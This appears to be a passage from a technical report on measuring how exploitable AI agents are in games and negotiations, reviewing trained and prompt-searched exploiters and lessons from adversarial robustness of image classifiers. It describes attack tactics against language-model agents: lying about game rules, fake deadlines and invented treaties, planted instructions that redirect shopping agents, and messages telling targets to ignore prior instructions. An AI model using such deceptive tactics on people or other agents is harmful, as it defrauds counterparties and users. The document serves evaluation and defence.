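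A search can miss a rare trigger. If the flawed tit-for-tat agent's trigger were one particular sequence of 20 moves instead of four, random play would produce it in about one 30-round match in 95,000. At that rate, a training run of 64,000 matches would miss it about half the time. The chance of missing it would be higher in practice, because the agent otherwise plays tit-for-tat, and training would soon teach the exploiter to cooperate instead of trying unusual sequences.

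A successful search for an exploiter is much stronger evidence than a failed one. *Reinforcement Learning* trained an exploiter against each of several fixed agents until the exploiter stopped improving. It won more than half its games against every agent, which showed that none of the agents was close to equilibrium play.

A failed search for exploits is more informative if the tester also plants a known flaw in a copy of the target and checks that the same search finds it. Repeating the search with different starting points and learning rates also helps. The tester should then report that no exploiter gained more than a stated amount within a stated budget, rather than call the agent unexploitable.

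### Exploiters that sabotage themselves

Go is zero-sum, so an exploiter that hurts its target also helps itself. In games that are not zero-sum, an exploiter rewarded only for harming its target may lower both players' scores. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025) call this self-sabotage in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*. In a simplified version of their example, two players each get 1 if they choose the same colour, red or blue, and 0 if they choose different ones. The exploiter can also refuse to choose, which gives both players −1. An exploiter rewarded only for harm always refuses, so every target scores −1 and the test cannot distinguish good agents from bad ones.

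Lauffer and colleagues address this by allowing only exploiters whose strategy is a best response to some possible partner. This rules out refusing, because choosing either colour always earns more. Choosing blue is still allowed, since it is the best reply to a partner who chooses blue. The exploiter can therefore still take advantage of a target that always chooses red, but the target can now guarantee itself an average of 0.5, whichever colour the exploiter picks, by choosing each colour half the time.

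Rational policy gradient, their training method, enforces this rule with an extra agent called a manipulator. The exploiter trains only to earn a high payoff, mostly with the manipulator as its partner. The manipulator learns to play so that an exploiter adapted to it will do badly with the target. When training ends, the tester discards the manipulator and keeps the exploiter.

Lauffer and colleagues compared these exploiters with an ordinary harm-maximiser in a coin-collecting game. The harm-maximiser reduced every target's score to 0 by collecting no coins. A target trained in self-play scored 0.96 against one version of the new method, which made it look very robust. The same target scored only 0.16 against another version, which searched for partners with whom the target did much worse than a different agent could. A target trained for robustness scored about 0.85 against both versions,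 so a tester using only the first would have wrongly ranked the self-play target as more robust.

The method also exposed a weakness in a target agent playing Overcooked, a cooking game in which the players share their reward. The target scored 240 with a copy of itself but 4.6 with the exploiter, because it relied on both cooks moving clockwise around the kitchen and the exploiter moved the other way. The target failed to adapt, but the exploiter did not benefit.

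The rule excludes very little in the prisoner's dilemma. Always defect is a best response to always cooperate, so the rule allows an exploiter to use it even against tit-for-tat, where it lowers the exploiter's own payoff too. A tester who wants a self-interested exploiter can reward it for its own payoff, as Piche and colleagues did with language models.

### Three games for language models

Piche and colleagues trained some agents to resist exploitation and others to exploit fixed opponents. They used three games of ten rounds each, the simplest of which was the prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs. They left out the game's name and called the moves A and B to make it harder for a model to rely on what it had read about the game.

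In Split No-Comm, two players divide ten hats, ten books and ten balls in each round. An item is worth either 1 or 10 points to a player, and both players can see all the values. One kind of item is always worth more to the first player, another is worth more to the second, and the third is worth the same to both. Without talking, the players simultaneously request up to ten of each kind. If their requests for a kind add up to more than ten, each player gets a share in proportion to its request.

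When both players cooperate, each leaves the other the kind of item the other values more, and they split the third kind equally. Each then averages 127.5 points a round. If both ask for everything, each gets half of everything and averages 82.5. Asking for more never lowers a player's payoff in that round, so both are tempted to do it.

Trust-and-Split adds conversation. The players divide ten coins, and each privately receives rock, paper or scissors. Coins are worth 10 points each to the player with the winning hand and 1 each to the other. Each player sends one message before requesting coins, and can use it to reveal their hand or lie about it. Both hands become public at the end of the round, so a player can punish a lie later. Honest cooperators average 50 points a round, while two players who always ask for everything average 27.5.

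Models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families ended up greedy in all three games when they were trained against themselves with ordinary reinforcement learning.

### How Advantage Alignment changes learning

Ordinary reinforcement learning makes a move more likely if its advantage is positive, meaning that the agent did better after the move than it would have expected to do. Piche and colleagues adapted an alternative, Advantage Alignment, which Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2025), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, had developed to help learning agents reach outcomes that benefit both sides. It replaces the advantage with:

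credit for a move in round t = Aₜ + βγBₜ(γAₜ₋₁ + γ²Aₜ₋₂ + …)

A is the agent's advantage and B is its partner's. The discount γ is below 1, so recent rounds count more, and β sets the strength of the added term. The sum in brackets is positive if the match has gone well for the agent so far and negative if it has gone badly.

Suppose cooperating has an advantage of −1 for the agent and 2 for its partner, with β = 1 and γ = 0.9. If the bracket equals 1, the credit is −1 + 1.8 = 0.8, and the agent becomes more likely to cooperate in that situation. If the bracket equals −1, the credit is −2.8, and the agent becomes less likely to cooperate. The agent learns to help partners after good rounds and to stop after bad ones, much like tit-for-tat. It needs the partner's payoffs only during training.

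Removing the added term made the agents greedy in all three games. Agents also played some of their training matches against earlier versions of themselves, and without these matches their average in Split No-Comm fell from 111 to 83. To reduce the effect of luck, the researchers compared each match with others that had the same random values or hands. Without this comparison, the average in Trust-and-Split fell from 41 to 27.

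### Results against cooperators and defectors

Piche and colleagues trained eight Advantage Alignment agents for each game, all from the small model Qwen 2.5 7B. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents generally cooperated with copies of themselves and with unconditional cooperators. Against defectors, they lost the first round and then defected too.

The table gives average points per round in the other two games, with the partner's payoff in brackets. The exploitation loss is how far the agent's payoff falls below its security level, which is 82.5 in Split No-Comm and 27.5 in Trust-and-Split. A player can guarantee these averages by always asking for everything. The exploiter's gain is how much more it earns than a cooperator does with the same agent.

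| Game and target agent | With itself | With a cooperator | Against a defector | Exploitation loss | Exploiter's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split No-Comm: cooperator | 127.5 | 127.5 (127.5) | 68.3 (141.7) | 14.2 | 14.2 |
| Split No-Comm: Advantage Alignment | 109.8 | 134 (102.7) | 82.0 (86.5) | 0.5 | −16.2 |
| Trust-and-Split: cooperator | 49.9 | 49.9 (49.9) | 17.5 (50.6) | 10.0 | 0.7 |
| Trust-and-Split: Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 44.9 (37.1) | 26.2 (30.0) | 1.3 | −7.1 |

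Agents trained with Advantage Alignment gave up some cooperation for much better protection against exploitation. They lost almost nothing to defectors, who would have earned more by cooperating with them. But they also exploited unconditional cooperators. In Split No-Comm, they earned 134 and the cooperator earned 102.7, when both could have earned 127.5.

The cooperators in Trust-and-Split show why a report needs both exploitation measures. A defector gained only 0.7 points by exploiting them, mostly because many of the coins it grabbed were worth little to it, but the cooperators earned 32 points less than they did with each other.

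The averages for Advantage Alignment also hide large differences between agents. In both of these games, two of the eight training runs produced greedy agents. If those two earned 82.5 with themselves in Split No-Comm, the other six averaged about 119, so the overall average of 109.8 matches neither group. Because a developer normally deploys one agent, a tester should report each agent's profile separately.

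### Exploiters trained against fixed language models

Piche and colleagues trained another Qwen 2.5 7B model to maximise its own payoff in Trust-and-Split against a frozen opponent. The first target was GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. The exploiter did badly at first, but after about 50 training steps it began to gain at the target's expense, and the gap between their payoffs kept growing. The researchers ran the experiment three times.

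The exploiter succeeded partly by misstating the rules. For example, when it held scissors and the target held rock, it would claim that scissors beat rock, so the coins were worth more to it and the target should ask for fewer. GPT-OSS-120B accepted such claims. In a published example, its reasoning covered the arithmetic of the split but not the possibility that its partner was lying. Scripted defectors that only ask for too much would not have revealed this weakness.

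An exploiter can therefore be much smaller than its target. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* gives related evidence from bargaining, where a trained model with 30 billion parameters obtained more than twice the surplus of much larger general-purpose models.

Piche and colleagues found a similar pattern with GPT-5 nano, although exploitation began only after about 150 steps. They ran that experiment once, because it took 56 hours on a graphics processor and cost about $300 in fees. One run is not enough to show that GPT-5 nano is harder to exploit. Both models also used low reasoning effort, and longer reasoning might have helped them detect the false claims. Neither result is much evidence about the strongest current models.

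The same kind of training had the opposite effect against the Advantage Alignment agents. The learner could not profit from exploitation and instead became cooperative, on average over eight runs. This is better evidence than the failed search in chess, because the learner did improve its payoff and the best strategy it found was to cooperate. The fixed defectors in the table also earned less than cooperators did, which supports the same conclusion.

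The result is still a lower bound on exploitability. The learner used one training algorithm and started from the same base model as its target, so a different search might have found a lie or an argument that worked. Piche and colleagues offer no worst-case guarantee. Their method may also depend on the model, since all three attempts to train Olmo 3 7B with the same settings ended in malformed output.

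### Targets that keep learning

An exploiter trained against a frozen target can't find weaknesses in how the target learns. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) had two copies of a small Gemma model learn the repeated prisoner's dilemma by playing each other. When both learned in the ordinary way, they came to defect and earned 1 point a round each. The researchers then replaced one copy with a "shaper", which they rewarded for its total payoff over several of its opponent's updates. The shaper first cooperated often enough to keep its opponent cooperating, then gradually defected more. By the end it earned 3.96 points a round and its opponent 0.10, even though the opponent could have guaranteed itself 1 by defecting.

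The shaper worked by changing what its opponent learned, so an exploiter trained against a frozen copy of that opponent could not have used this method. If an agent will keep learning after deployment, the tester should also let it update during the test and report its payoffs before and after the updates.

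## Finding exploiters with language models

A language model can search for exploits without any training, by changing only the instructions it plays from. It writes a tactic, plays it against the target agent, and uses the resulting payoff to write another. *Steering Language Models with Game-Theoretic Solvers* (2024) describes an early version. The model proposes a set number of candidates, a program scores each one against the other players' current strategies, and the search keeps the best. A suggested refinement also gives the model the earlier scores to improve on.

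### Searching for profit

Wang and colleagues ran this kind of search with GPT-5.2 as the attacker:

1. The attacker starts with a plain prompt that gives the rules, its private values and an instruction to maximise its own payoff.
2. The search writes three variants of each prompt in its pool, changing only how the attacker talks and negotiates.
3. Each variant plays matches against the frozen target, and the game program returns the attacker's average surplus.
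4. The four most profitable variants form the next pool, and the cycle repeats for five rounds.

The search starts from a single prompt and produces 48 variants per target. Its only feedback is the attacker's surplus. Nobody labels messages as attacks, so the search keeps whatever increases that surplus, including honest hard bargaining.

The search needs far fewer matches than reinforcement learning, which often takes millions of simulated games (Hennes, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Code-Space Response Oracles*). It also works with models that the tester can reach only through a paid service. However, each match requires model calls on both sides, and the total can become large.

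The two methods also tend to find different exploits. Reinforcement learning can discover an odd sequence of moves that nobody would think to write down, like the rings that defeated KataGo. A language model is trained on a lot of text about bargaining and fraud, so it can invent a false deadline on its first attempt, which an exploiter that starts from random behaviour would practically never do.

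The result of a language-model search is also easier to read, because the winning tactic is text. Hennes and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write whole strategies as commented programs. One of their poker programs estimates how often the opponent folds and uses this to calculate the expected profit from a raise. A reader can tell from the code that the program will bluff with any hand against a player who always folds.

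In their method, the model can read the opponents' code too. It would probably spot the hidden trigger in the flawed tit-for-tat agent at once, even if the trigger were 20 moves long. When the target is a language model, there is no such code to read, so the search has to rely on transcripts and scores.

### Four games and six targets

Wang and colleagues used four games of up to ten turns, in which both sides could send free-form messages. Two were the division of 100 points and the sealed-bid auction described earlier. In the third, a buyer and a seller negotiated the price of an item worth 80 to the buyer and 40 to the seller. In the fourth, two players could contribute to a project that cost 100 and was worth 70 to each, and both got their money back if the contributions fell short.

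After the search, the optimised attacker played 20 new matches against its target. The baseline was the same attacker with its original prompt. The table shows the attacker's average surplus before and after the search:

| Target | Division of 100 points | Auction | Trade | Shared project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.5 → 65.00 | 12.2 → 29.15 | 29.1 → 60.26 | 14.5 → 70.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.0 → 64.45 | 14.49 → 20.49 | 25.65 → 48.75 | 21.0 → 45.50 |
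| MiniMax-M2.5 | 21.5 → 57.85 | 6.8 → 24.05 | 24.55 → 48.50 | 17.25 → 39.00 |
| GLM-4.6 | 22.0 → 55.25 | 9.15 → 27.60 | 24.8 → 45.25 | 16.0 → 37.75 |
| Kimi-K2 | 21.25 → 42.40 | 4.45 → 27.35 | 19.68 → 40.50 | 19.75 → 30.00 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.25 → 39.10 | 7.62 → 16.80 | 17.85 → 36.75 | 16.5 → 31.30 |

In the division game, the baseline attacker earned between 20.25 and 22 from every target, close to the 20 it would get from an equal split. A test with that fixed opponent would have made the six models look nearly identical. The optimised attackers' averages ranged from 39.10 to 65.00.

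In every game except the auction, the two players' surpluses can add up to at most 40, so if the attacker averaged more than 40, the target averaged less than the 0 it could have secured. This happened in 12 of the 18 pairings in those games. The worst case was GPT-OSS-120B in the shared project, where the attacker earned the maximum of 70 in every match, so it paid nothing while the target paid at least 100 for something worth 70. GPT-OSS-120B also let the attacker win every auction they played, at an average price of 0.85.

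The ranking of targets depends on the game. Kimi-K2 had the second-smallest increase in the division game and the largest in the auction. An average over the four games would hide this, so a tester should report the results for each game separately.

The researchers tabulate the target's own payoff only for the division game. They also tested a simple defence there. They gave each target the transcripts of its worst matches, asked it to summarise its mistakes as short rules, and added the rules to its prompt. The target's average surplus against the same attacker was:

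| Target | Original prompt | With added rules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | −25.00 | 7.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | −24.45 | 5.00 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | −17.85 | 1.55 |
| GLM-4.6 | −15.25 | 4.10 |
| Kimi-K2 | −2.40 | 5.70 |
| GPT-5.2 | −13.10 | 9.30 |

With the original prompt, the two sides' averages add up to exactly 40 for every target except GPT-5.2. The other five models therefore accepted a deal in every match, although refusing would have been better on average. GPT-5.2's refusals also make its result less certain, with a 95% interval of 25.28 to 52.92 for the attacker's average against it.

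The improvement in the last column shows only that the old attacks stopped working. In Go, new exploiters beat defences that had stopped earlier ones. Preliminary tests with newly optimised attackers were more encouraging here. The rules held up in most settings, but a minority of cases needed further rounds of attack and defence.

### Why a filter would miss many of the tactics

Many of the successful messages read like ordinary business correspondence. Some created urgency, for example by mentioning another offer that would expire soon. Others made claims about procedure, for example that a technical fault meant only the first contribution would count, so the target should pay nearly everything at once. Others cited plausible constraints, such as a budget cap or a cheaper supplier.

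A filter for hostile-looking text would let most of these through because their wording isn't hostile. Whether "my other offer expires today" is honest depends on whether the other offer exists, and the wording is the same either way. A filter strict enough to block that sentence would also block honest partners with real deadlines. Measuring the target's payoff avoids this problem because it reveals the loss however polite the message was.

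A filter would still catch some of the attacks. Wang and colleagues sorted the attackers' messages into 21 groups and published an example of each. Six openly tell the target to ignore its earlier instructions or strategy. They do not break down the attackers' profit by tactic, so it is unclear how much a filter would have reduced it. A tester could find out by filtering the messages sent to the target and running the search again.

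### Hand-written tactics in Magentic Marketplace

Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested manipulation with fixed texts instead of a search. It simulated a market in which customers' agents looked for a restaurant or a contractor and paid the one they chose. The researchers wrote an honest description for one business and five manipulative versions, which used fake awards, invented popularity, scares about competitors, and a weaker and a stronger set of planted instructions to the customer's agent.

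They scored each version by the average number of payments the business received, out of a possible 3. With GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the score typically stayed below 1. The main exception was Gemini, which reached 1.6 with the stronger planted instructions in the restaurant market. GPT-4o and two smaller open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, did much worse, and planted instructions often redirected all their payments. Fake awards and invented popularity also worked on the two open models.

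An honest business gets some payments too, so the exploiter's gain here is the increase in payments over what it would get with an honest description. The customer's loss is a separate quantity, because an agent might pay the manipulative business and still get what its user wanted.

The same study found a weakness that can be exploited without manipulative text. Customers' agents chose the first proposal they received 60% to 100% of the time, even when the businesses were identical. An exploiter could profit by answering quickly with a poor offer, and no text filter would detect it.

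### Getting past the obvious tactics

A search that starts from a language model's first ideas tends to keep finding the same few tactics. *EvoEmo* (2025), which evolves emotional strategies for price negotiation, describes pressure and mild deception as a local optimum that the search finds easily. From there, small changes to the prompt rarely produce better tactics.

Huang, Payne and colleagues had the same problem at Microsoft, as they describe in *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*. When they asked models for adversarial tactics, they got familiar ones, such as extreme opening offers and appeals to authority, which the targets mostly resisted. They then gave a model 2,500 Wikipedia articles, on subjects from game theory and marketing to Soviet history, and asked for tactics based on each. This produced about 30,000 strategies, including citing an invented treaty that capped the price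 of coffee beans and claiming that a payment system could not go above a certain amount.

In their test market, a seller had ten coffee beans worth $4 each to it, and a GPT-5 buyer valued them at $8 each. When GPT-5 was also the seller and the buyer had no special tactics, all 1,000 matches ended with both sides better off. With the generated strategies, sellers accepted less than $4 a bean in the following share of matches:

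| Seller | Matches that ended in a loss |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.2% |
| GPT-5 | 0.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 17.1% |

The conversations also became more varied. A measure of repeated phrasing fell from 0.85 to 0.47, where lower means less repetition.

At a loss rate of 0.5%, a set of 20 matches has about a 10% chance of including at least one loss, and a tester would need about 600 matches to raise that chance to 95%. The rate is also an average over thousands of tactics, so it is weak evidence about the worst case. The same average could come from a few tactics that work nearly every time or from many that rarely work. Replaying the successful tactics would distinguish these cases, and a search guided by profit could then start from those tactics.

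### Other weaknesses of the method

The search can find only exploits that the attacker model can think of and carry out. Wang and colleagues used GPT-5.2 against every target, which makes the results comparable but doesn't show how much a stronger attacker would have earned. As with a trained exploiter, the result is therefore a lower bound on exploitability.

Some models refuse to act as the exploiter. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), where one model learns to play both attacker and defender, some versions of Llama 3.1 refused to write attacks, but Qwen models did not. A refusal gains the attacker nothing, so it can make the target look robust. The tester should count refusals separately and switch to another attacker model if they are common.

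The results of a search depend heavily on the wording and content of its prompt. In repeated rock, paper, scissors, Hennes and colleagues scored strategies by their average result minus their worst loss. When Gemini wrote each strategy in one attempt, the score was 63.5 if the prompt described the opponents in words, −54.3 if it contained their code, and −478.9 if it left them out. Scores with the code prompt also varied widely between runs. A tester who ran one search with one prompt could therefore badly underestimate what the attacker can do.

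### Does the 2023 finding still hold?

*Welfare Diplomacy* (2023) found prompted language models "significantly less effective" as exploiters than its combination of GPT-4 and a trained policy. This finding appears in a footnote that gives no figures and does not mention a search with feedback. Diplomacy also requires moving armies carefully, which the trained policy, unlike GPT-4, had practised.

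The bargaining results show that a newer model can exploit other models heavily without any training. Hennes and colleagues compared programs written by Gemini with neural networks trained by reinforcement learning. Both methods built poker strategies by repeatedly searching for a best response to earlier ones. Over 100 hands against a player who always calls, the programs won 110.3 on average and the networks 57.7. But poker is zero-sum, the games had no conversation, and neither method searched for a best response to that particular player.

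However, the trained buyer in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* captured significantly more surplus than models over ten times its size. Before training, it opened with offers close to its spending limit. It soon learned to open low, then went through a period of failed deals before it learned to persuade sellers. A prompt search would probably find the low opening offer quickly, but the study did not test whether it would also find ways to persuade sellers.

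The 2023 finding therefore no longer holds for language models in general, but it may still hold for games that need long practice. None of these studies compares prompt search and reinforcement learning against the same target with the same budget in a social dilemma. Until one does, a tester who has the resources for both should run both. The two methods' results sometimes agree. Piche and colleagues exploited GPT-OSS-120B with a trained opponent, and the same model gave the prompted attacker its highest payoff in all four of Wang and colleagues' games. Both kinds of attacker misstated the rules.

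### What to publish

A result from a searched exploiter means little without an account of the search. A report should give:

- the attacker model, its version and settings, its starting prompt, and any material used to vary its ideas
- the search budget: the number of rounds, variants and matches per variant, and the total cost
- the number of separate searches, including those that found nothing
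- the number of new matches used for the final score, and the payoffs of both sides
- how often the attacker refused to play, and how many matches the tester left out

The number of searches matters because each additional search raises the chance of finding an exploit. If a single search has a 30% chance of finding a serious exploit, five independent searches have an 83% chance of finding at least one. Omitted matches can matter just as much. Wang and colleagues excluded matches in which a player's action broke the required format, so their results would not include tactics that work by confusing the target into invalid replies.

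The report should also state whether the tactics work on other targets. Wang and colleagues optimised a separate attacker for each target and did not test the attackers on other targets. At 20 matches per pairing, playing six attackers against six targets would take 720 matches per game. Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench* suggests that at least some tactics would carry over. It tested hand-designed and whimsical tactics on four models, and in a calendar task the results of GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash fell substantially. In its marketplace task, the models' scores were already near zero with ordinary sellers, so they could not fall much further.

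A tactic that works on several targets is a good candidate for the fixed exploiter panel. One that works on a single target still reveals a weakness, but its profit should not count in a ranking of models unless the other models have faced an equally thorough search.

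## Lessons from clean and robust accuracy in image classification

For years, researchers have reported a similar pair of results for image classifiers, which assign labels such as "cat" or "truck" to images. An adversarial example is an image altered slightly, often too slightly for people to notice, so that the classifier labels it wrongly. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly when an adversary may alter each image within a stated limit.

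Researchers report both clean and robust accuracy because a classifier with high clean accuracy can still fail on every altered image. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard for defended classifiers, an ordinary network labels 94.78% of unaltered images correctly and 0% of altered ones. Conversely, no alteration can change the output of a classifier that always outputs "cat", but with ten equally common labels it is right only 10% of the time.

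### What robust accuracy measures

The ordinary network's figures come from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes. The adversary may change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. For a classifier f, an image x with the correct label y, and a limit ε, the two measures are:

clean accuracy = share of test images with f(x) = y

robust accuracy = share of test images with f(x′) = y for every x′ within ε of x

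An image counts as a failure if even one alteration succeeds. Calculating robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard in general, as *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) notes, so no known method is fast enough for every large network. Testers instead run an attack that searches for a successful alteration. The usual attack calculates the gradient, which shows how to change each colour value to increase the classifier's error. It takes a small step in that direction, brings the image back within the limit if necessary, and repeats.

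An attack can miss harmful alterations, so the measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true one. Similarly, a learned exploiter gives only a lower bound on exploitability.

### Natural error and boundary error

A classifier can fail on an altered image because it is vulnerable or because it would have got the original wrong anyway. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, separate the two:

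robust error = natural error + boundary error

Robust error is 100% minus robust accuracy, and natural error is 100% minus clean accuracy. Boundary error is the share of images that the classifier labels correctly but that a permitted alteration can push across the boundary to another label. Their own classifier has a clean accuracy of 84.92% and a robust accuracy of 53.08% on RobustBench. Its robust error of 46.92% is 15.08% natural error plus 31.84% boundary error. For the ordinary network, natural error is only 5.22% and boundary error is 94.78%.

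Zhang and colleagues built a training method, TRADES, on this split. It minimises the error on the original image plus the largest difference an alteration can make to the classifier's answer, with the second term multiplied by a weight. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, increasing the weight from 0.1 to 5 raised robust accuracy from 26.5% to 50.6% and lowered clean accuracy from 91.3% to 81.7%.

They also give an extreme example of the conflict. Points lie on a line divided into strips of width ε, and the correct label alternates from one strip to the next. A classifier that matches this pattern has 100% clean accuracy, but the adversary can move any point into a strip with the other label, so the classifier's robust accuracy is 0%. A classifier that always gives the same label scores 50% on both clean and robust accuracy.

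### Whether the two accuracies have to conflict

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues had already proved in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) that a conflict between clean and robust accuracy is unavoidable for some data. In their example, each item has one of two labels, and one strong feature matches the label 95% of the time. Many weak features are each only slightly correlated with the label, but their average identifies it more than 99% of the time. The adversary can shift every feature slightly, which is enough to reverse the weak features' correlation with the label but not the strong feature's.

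A classifier with 99% clean accuracy then has a robust accuracy of at most 19%. The strong feature is misleading in 5% of cases. Since the classifier is wrong in at most 1% of cases, it must get at least four-fifths of the misleading ones right, which it can do only by following the weak hints over the strong feature. If the adversary reverses the hints in a case where the strong feature is correct, the input looks exactly like a misleading case with the other label, so the classifier follows the hints at least four-fifths of the time and gets the answer wrong. Its robust accuracy is therefore at most a fifth of 95%, or 19%. A classifier that used only the strong feature would score 95% on both measures.

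Researchers who replied accepted the proof but disputed whether real images are like this. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the distance between images with different labels. On a scale from 0 to 1, any two such training images in CIFAR-10 differ by at least 0.21 in some colour value, about seven times the usual attack limit of 0.031. An altered image therefore stays closer to its own class than to any other. A classifier based on the exact distance to every class could have perfect clean and robust accuracy, so Yang and colleagues call the trade-off "not intrinsic".

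This shows that such a classifier exists, but not how to train one. Yang and colleagues attribute the gap to the training methods. Their adversarially trained network, which learned from altered images, had a robust accuracy of about 93% on its training images and 44% on new ones. Dropout, a standard technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, raised the robust accuracy of one TRADES network from 48.6% to 52.3% without lowering its clean accuracy.

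Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, point to a shortage of data as a cause of the tradeoff. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training reduced clean accuracy by less as the training set grew. Adding unlabelled images, and training the robust network to keep its predictions on them close to those of an ordinarily trained network, improved both clean and robust accuracy compared with adversarial training alone.

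In a third reply, *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022) object that the usual definition of robust error requires the same answer throughout the permitted range, even where the correct answer changes. They would instead compare each answer with the correct answer at the altered point. By that standard, the classifier with 0% robust accuracy in the strips example makes no mistakes, because it labels every point correctly after the adversary has moved it.

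The trade-off persists in practice. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 186 defended classifiers with ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10 with the limit of 8, the defended networks averaged 7.6 percentage points less clean accuracy than ordinary networks of the same or similar design. Across all four tests, only two defended networks beat their ordinary counterparts, each by about 0.4 points.

So a trade-off among existing systems can be real and serious yet avoidable. Likewise, if the more cooperative agents in a set are also more exploitable, this may only reflect how developers trained them. Tit-for-tat is much harder to exploit than a strategy of always cooperating, and it earns just as much with cooperative partners.

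### How weak tests misled the field

Many early defences seemed to work only because the tests were poor. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were said to resist an adversary with full knowledge of the network. Seven relied on making the gradient useless, so the standard attack failed even though harmful alterations still existed.

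Some of these defences passed the image through a cleaning step that had no usable gradient. Athalye and colleagues ran the cleaning step as normal but calculated the gradient as if the step had done nothing. Because a cleaned image closely resembles the original, this gradient was accurate enough to guide the attack. With this and similar methods, they completely broke six of the seven defences, reducing their accuracy to between 0% and 9%, and partly broke the seventh, reducing its accuracy to 55%. Adversarial training was one of the two defences that did not rely on making gradients unusable, and it kept an accuracy of 47%.

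An adaptive attack is one designed for a particular defence. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr et al., 2020) reports that almost no defences were tested against adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third were in 2018, and nearly all were by 2020. Even so, Tramèr and colleagues broke all 13 of the newer defences they examined. The original tests had often reused an adaptive attack that beat an earlier defence, without changing it to suit the new one. The successful attacks were usually simpler than those in the original tests.

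One of the 13 defences, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the largest values in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can change which values are kept, so the network's output changes abruptly and the gradient gives an attacker no useful direction. But the defence did little to remove the harmful alterations, and attacks that sample many points or use no gradient can still find them.

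People who test agents could make the same mistake. An attack that worked on last year's agent may fail on this year's for reasons that have little to do with security. The Go programs described earlier withstood old exploiters but lost to new ones.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

AutoAttack was meant to give every defence the same demanding test. It combines four attacks, some that use the network's gradients and some that don't, and has no settings to adjust. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) made it the standard test for its leaderboard, after a large study found that almost all defences had lower robust accuracy under AutoAttack than their original papers reported. The leaderboard also excludes some classifiers that standard attacks cannot test properly, such as those with zero gradients.

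RobustBench lists a second figure, the lowest robust accuracy that any known attack has achieved, because developers could otherwise design defences that resist AutoAttack and nothing else. These are some of its results for CIFAR-10 with the limit of 8:

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack | Robust accuracy, best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-ranked network (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
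| MeanSparse (2024) | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| Stable Neural ODE (2021) | 93.73% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| TRADES (2019) | 84.92% | 53.08% | 53.08% |
| Adversarial training (2018) | 87.14% | 44.04% | 44.04% |
| k-Winners-Take-All (2020) | 79.28% | 18.50% | 7.40% |
| Ordinary network | 94.78% | 0% | 0% |

MeanSparse, which adds a filtering step to the highest-ranked network, would rank first if AutoAttack were the only test, but an attack designed around that step moved it to second place. AutoAttack can issue a warning that its result may be too high. It did so for k-Winners-Take-All and Stable Neural ODE but not for MeanSparse.

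Known attacks beat AutoAttack by more than one percentage point for only four of the 98 defended classifiers on the list. This suggests that a good standard attack gives roughly correct results for most classifiers. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because perhaps nobody has tried very hard to break the lower-ranked ones.

One small network on the list has a mathematical proof that its robust accuracy is at least 32.24%. AutoAttack measured 32.64%, so the true figure is known to within 0.4 points. But its clean accuracy is only 44.73%. A tester can prove similar guarantees for simple strategies such as tit-for-tat, but not for today's language models in open conversation.

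Critics have questioned whether the test is realistic. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) found that even simple detectors could spot almost all of AutoAttack's alterations at the limit of 8. A real adversary would also want to avoid detection, so detectors need adaptive tests too. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) cites an early study in which attacks evaded all ten detection methods examined.

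Another problem with the scale is that its realistic maximum is about 90%, not 100%. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), who trained the highest-ranked network, also tested people. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* reports that humans get only about 90% of AutoAttack's images right, because some alterations change an image so much that its label no longer fits.

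The newest classifiers in this part of RobustBench date from 2024, so it reflects that period better than current work. The more recent *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* concludes that no defence yet combines provable guarantees, practical robustness and the ability to work at large scale. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that larger image classifiers tend to be more robust, but cites evidence that larger language models are not consistently so, and testers should therefore not assume that a more capable agent is harder to exploit.

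### Lessons for testing agents

The tester should declare in advance what the exploiter may do. Athalye and colleagues attacked each defence only within the limits its designers had accepted, which made the results hard to dismiss as unfair. For an agent, the declaration should cover what information the exploiter has about the agent, how many practice matches it gets, and whether it may send messages or lie. An exploiter that is given the agent's prompt is a much harder test than one given only the rules of the game.

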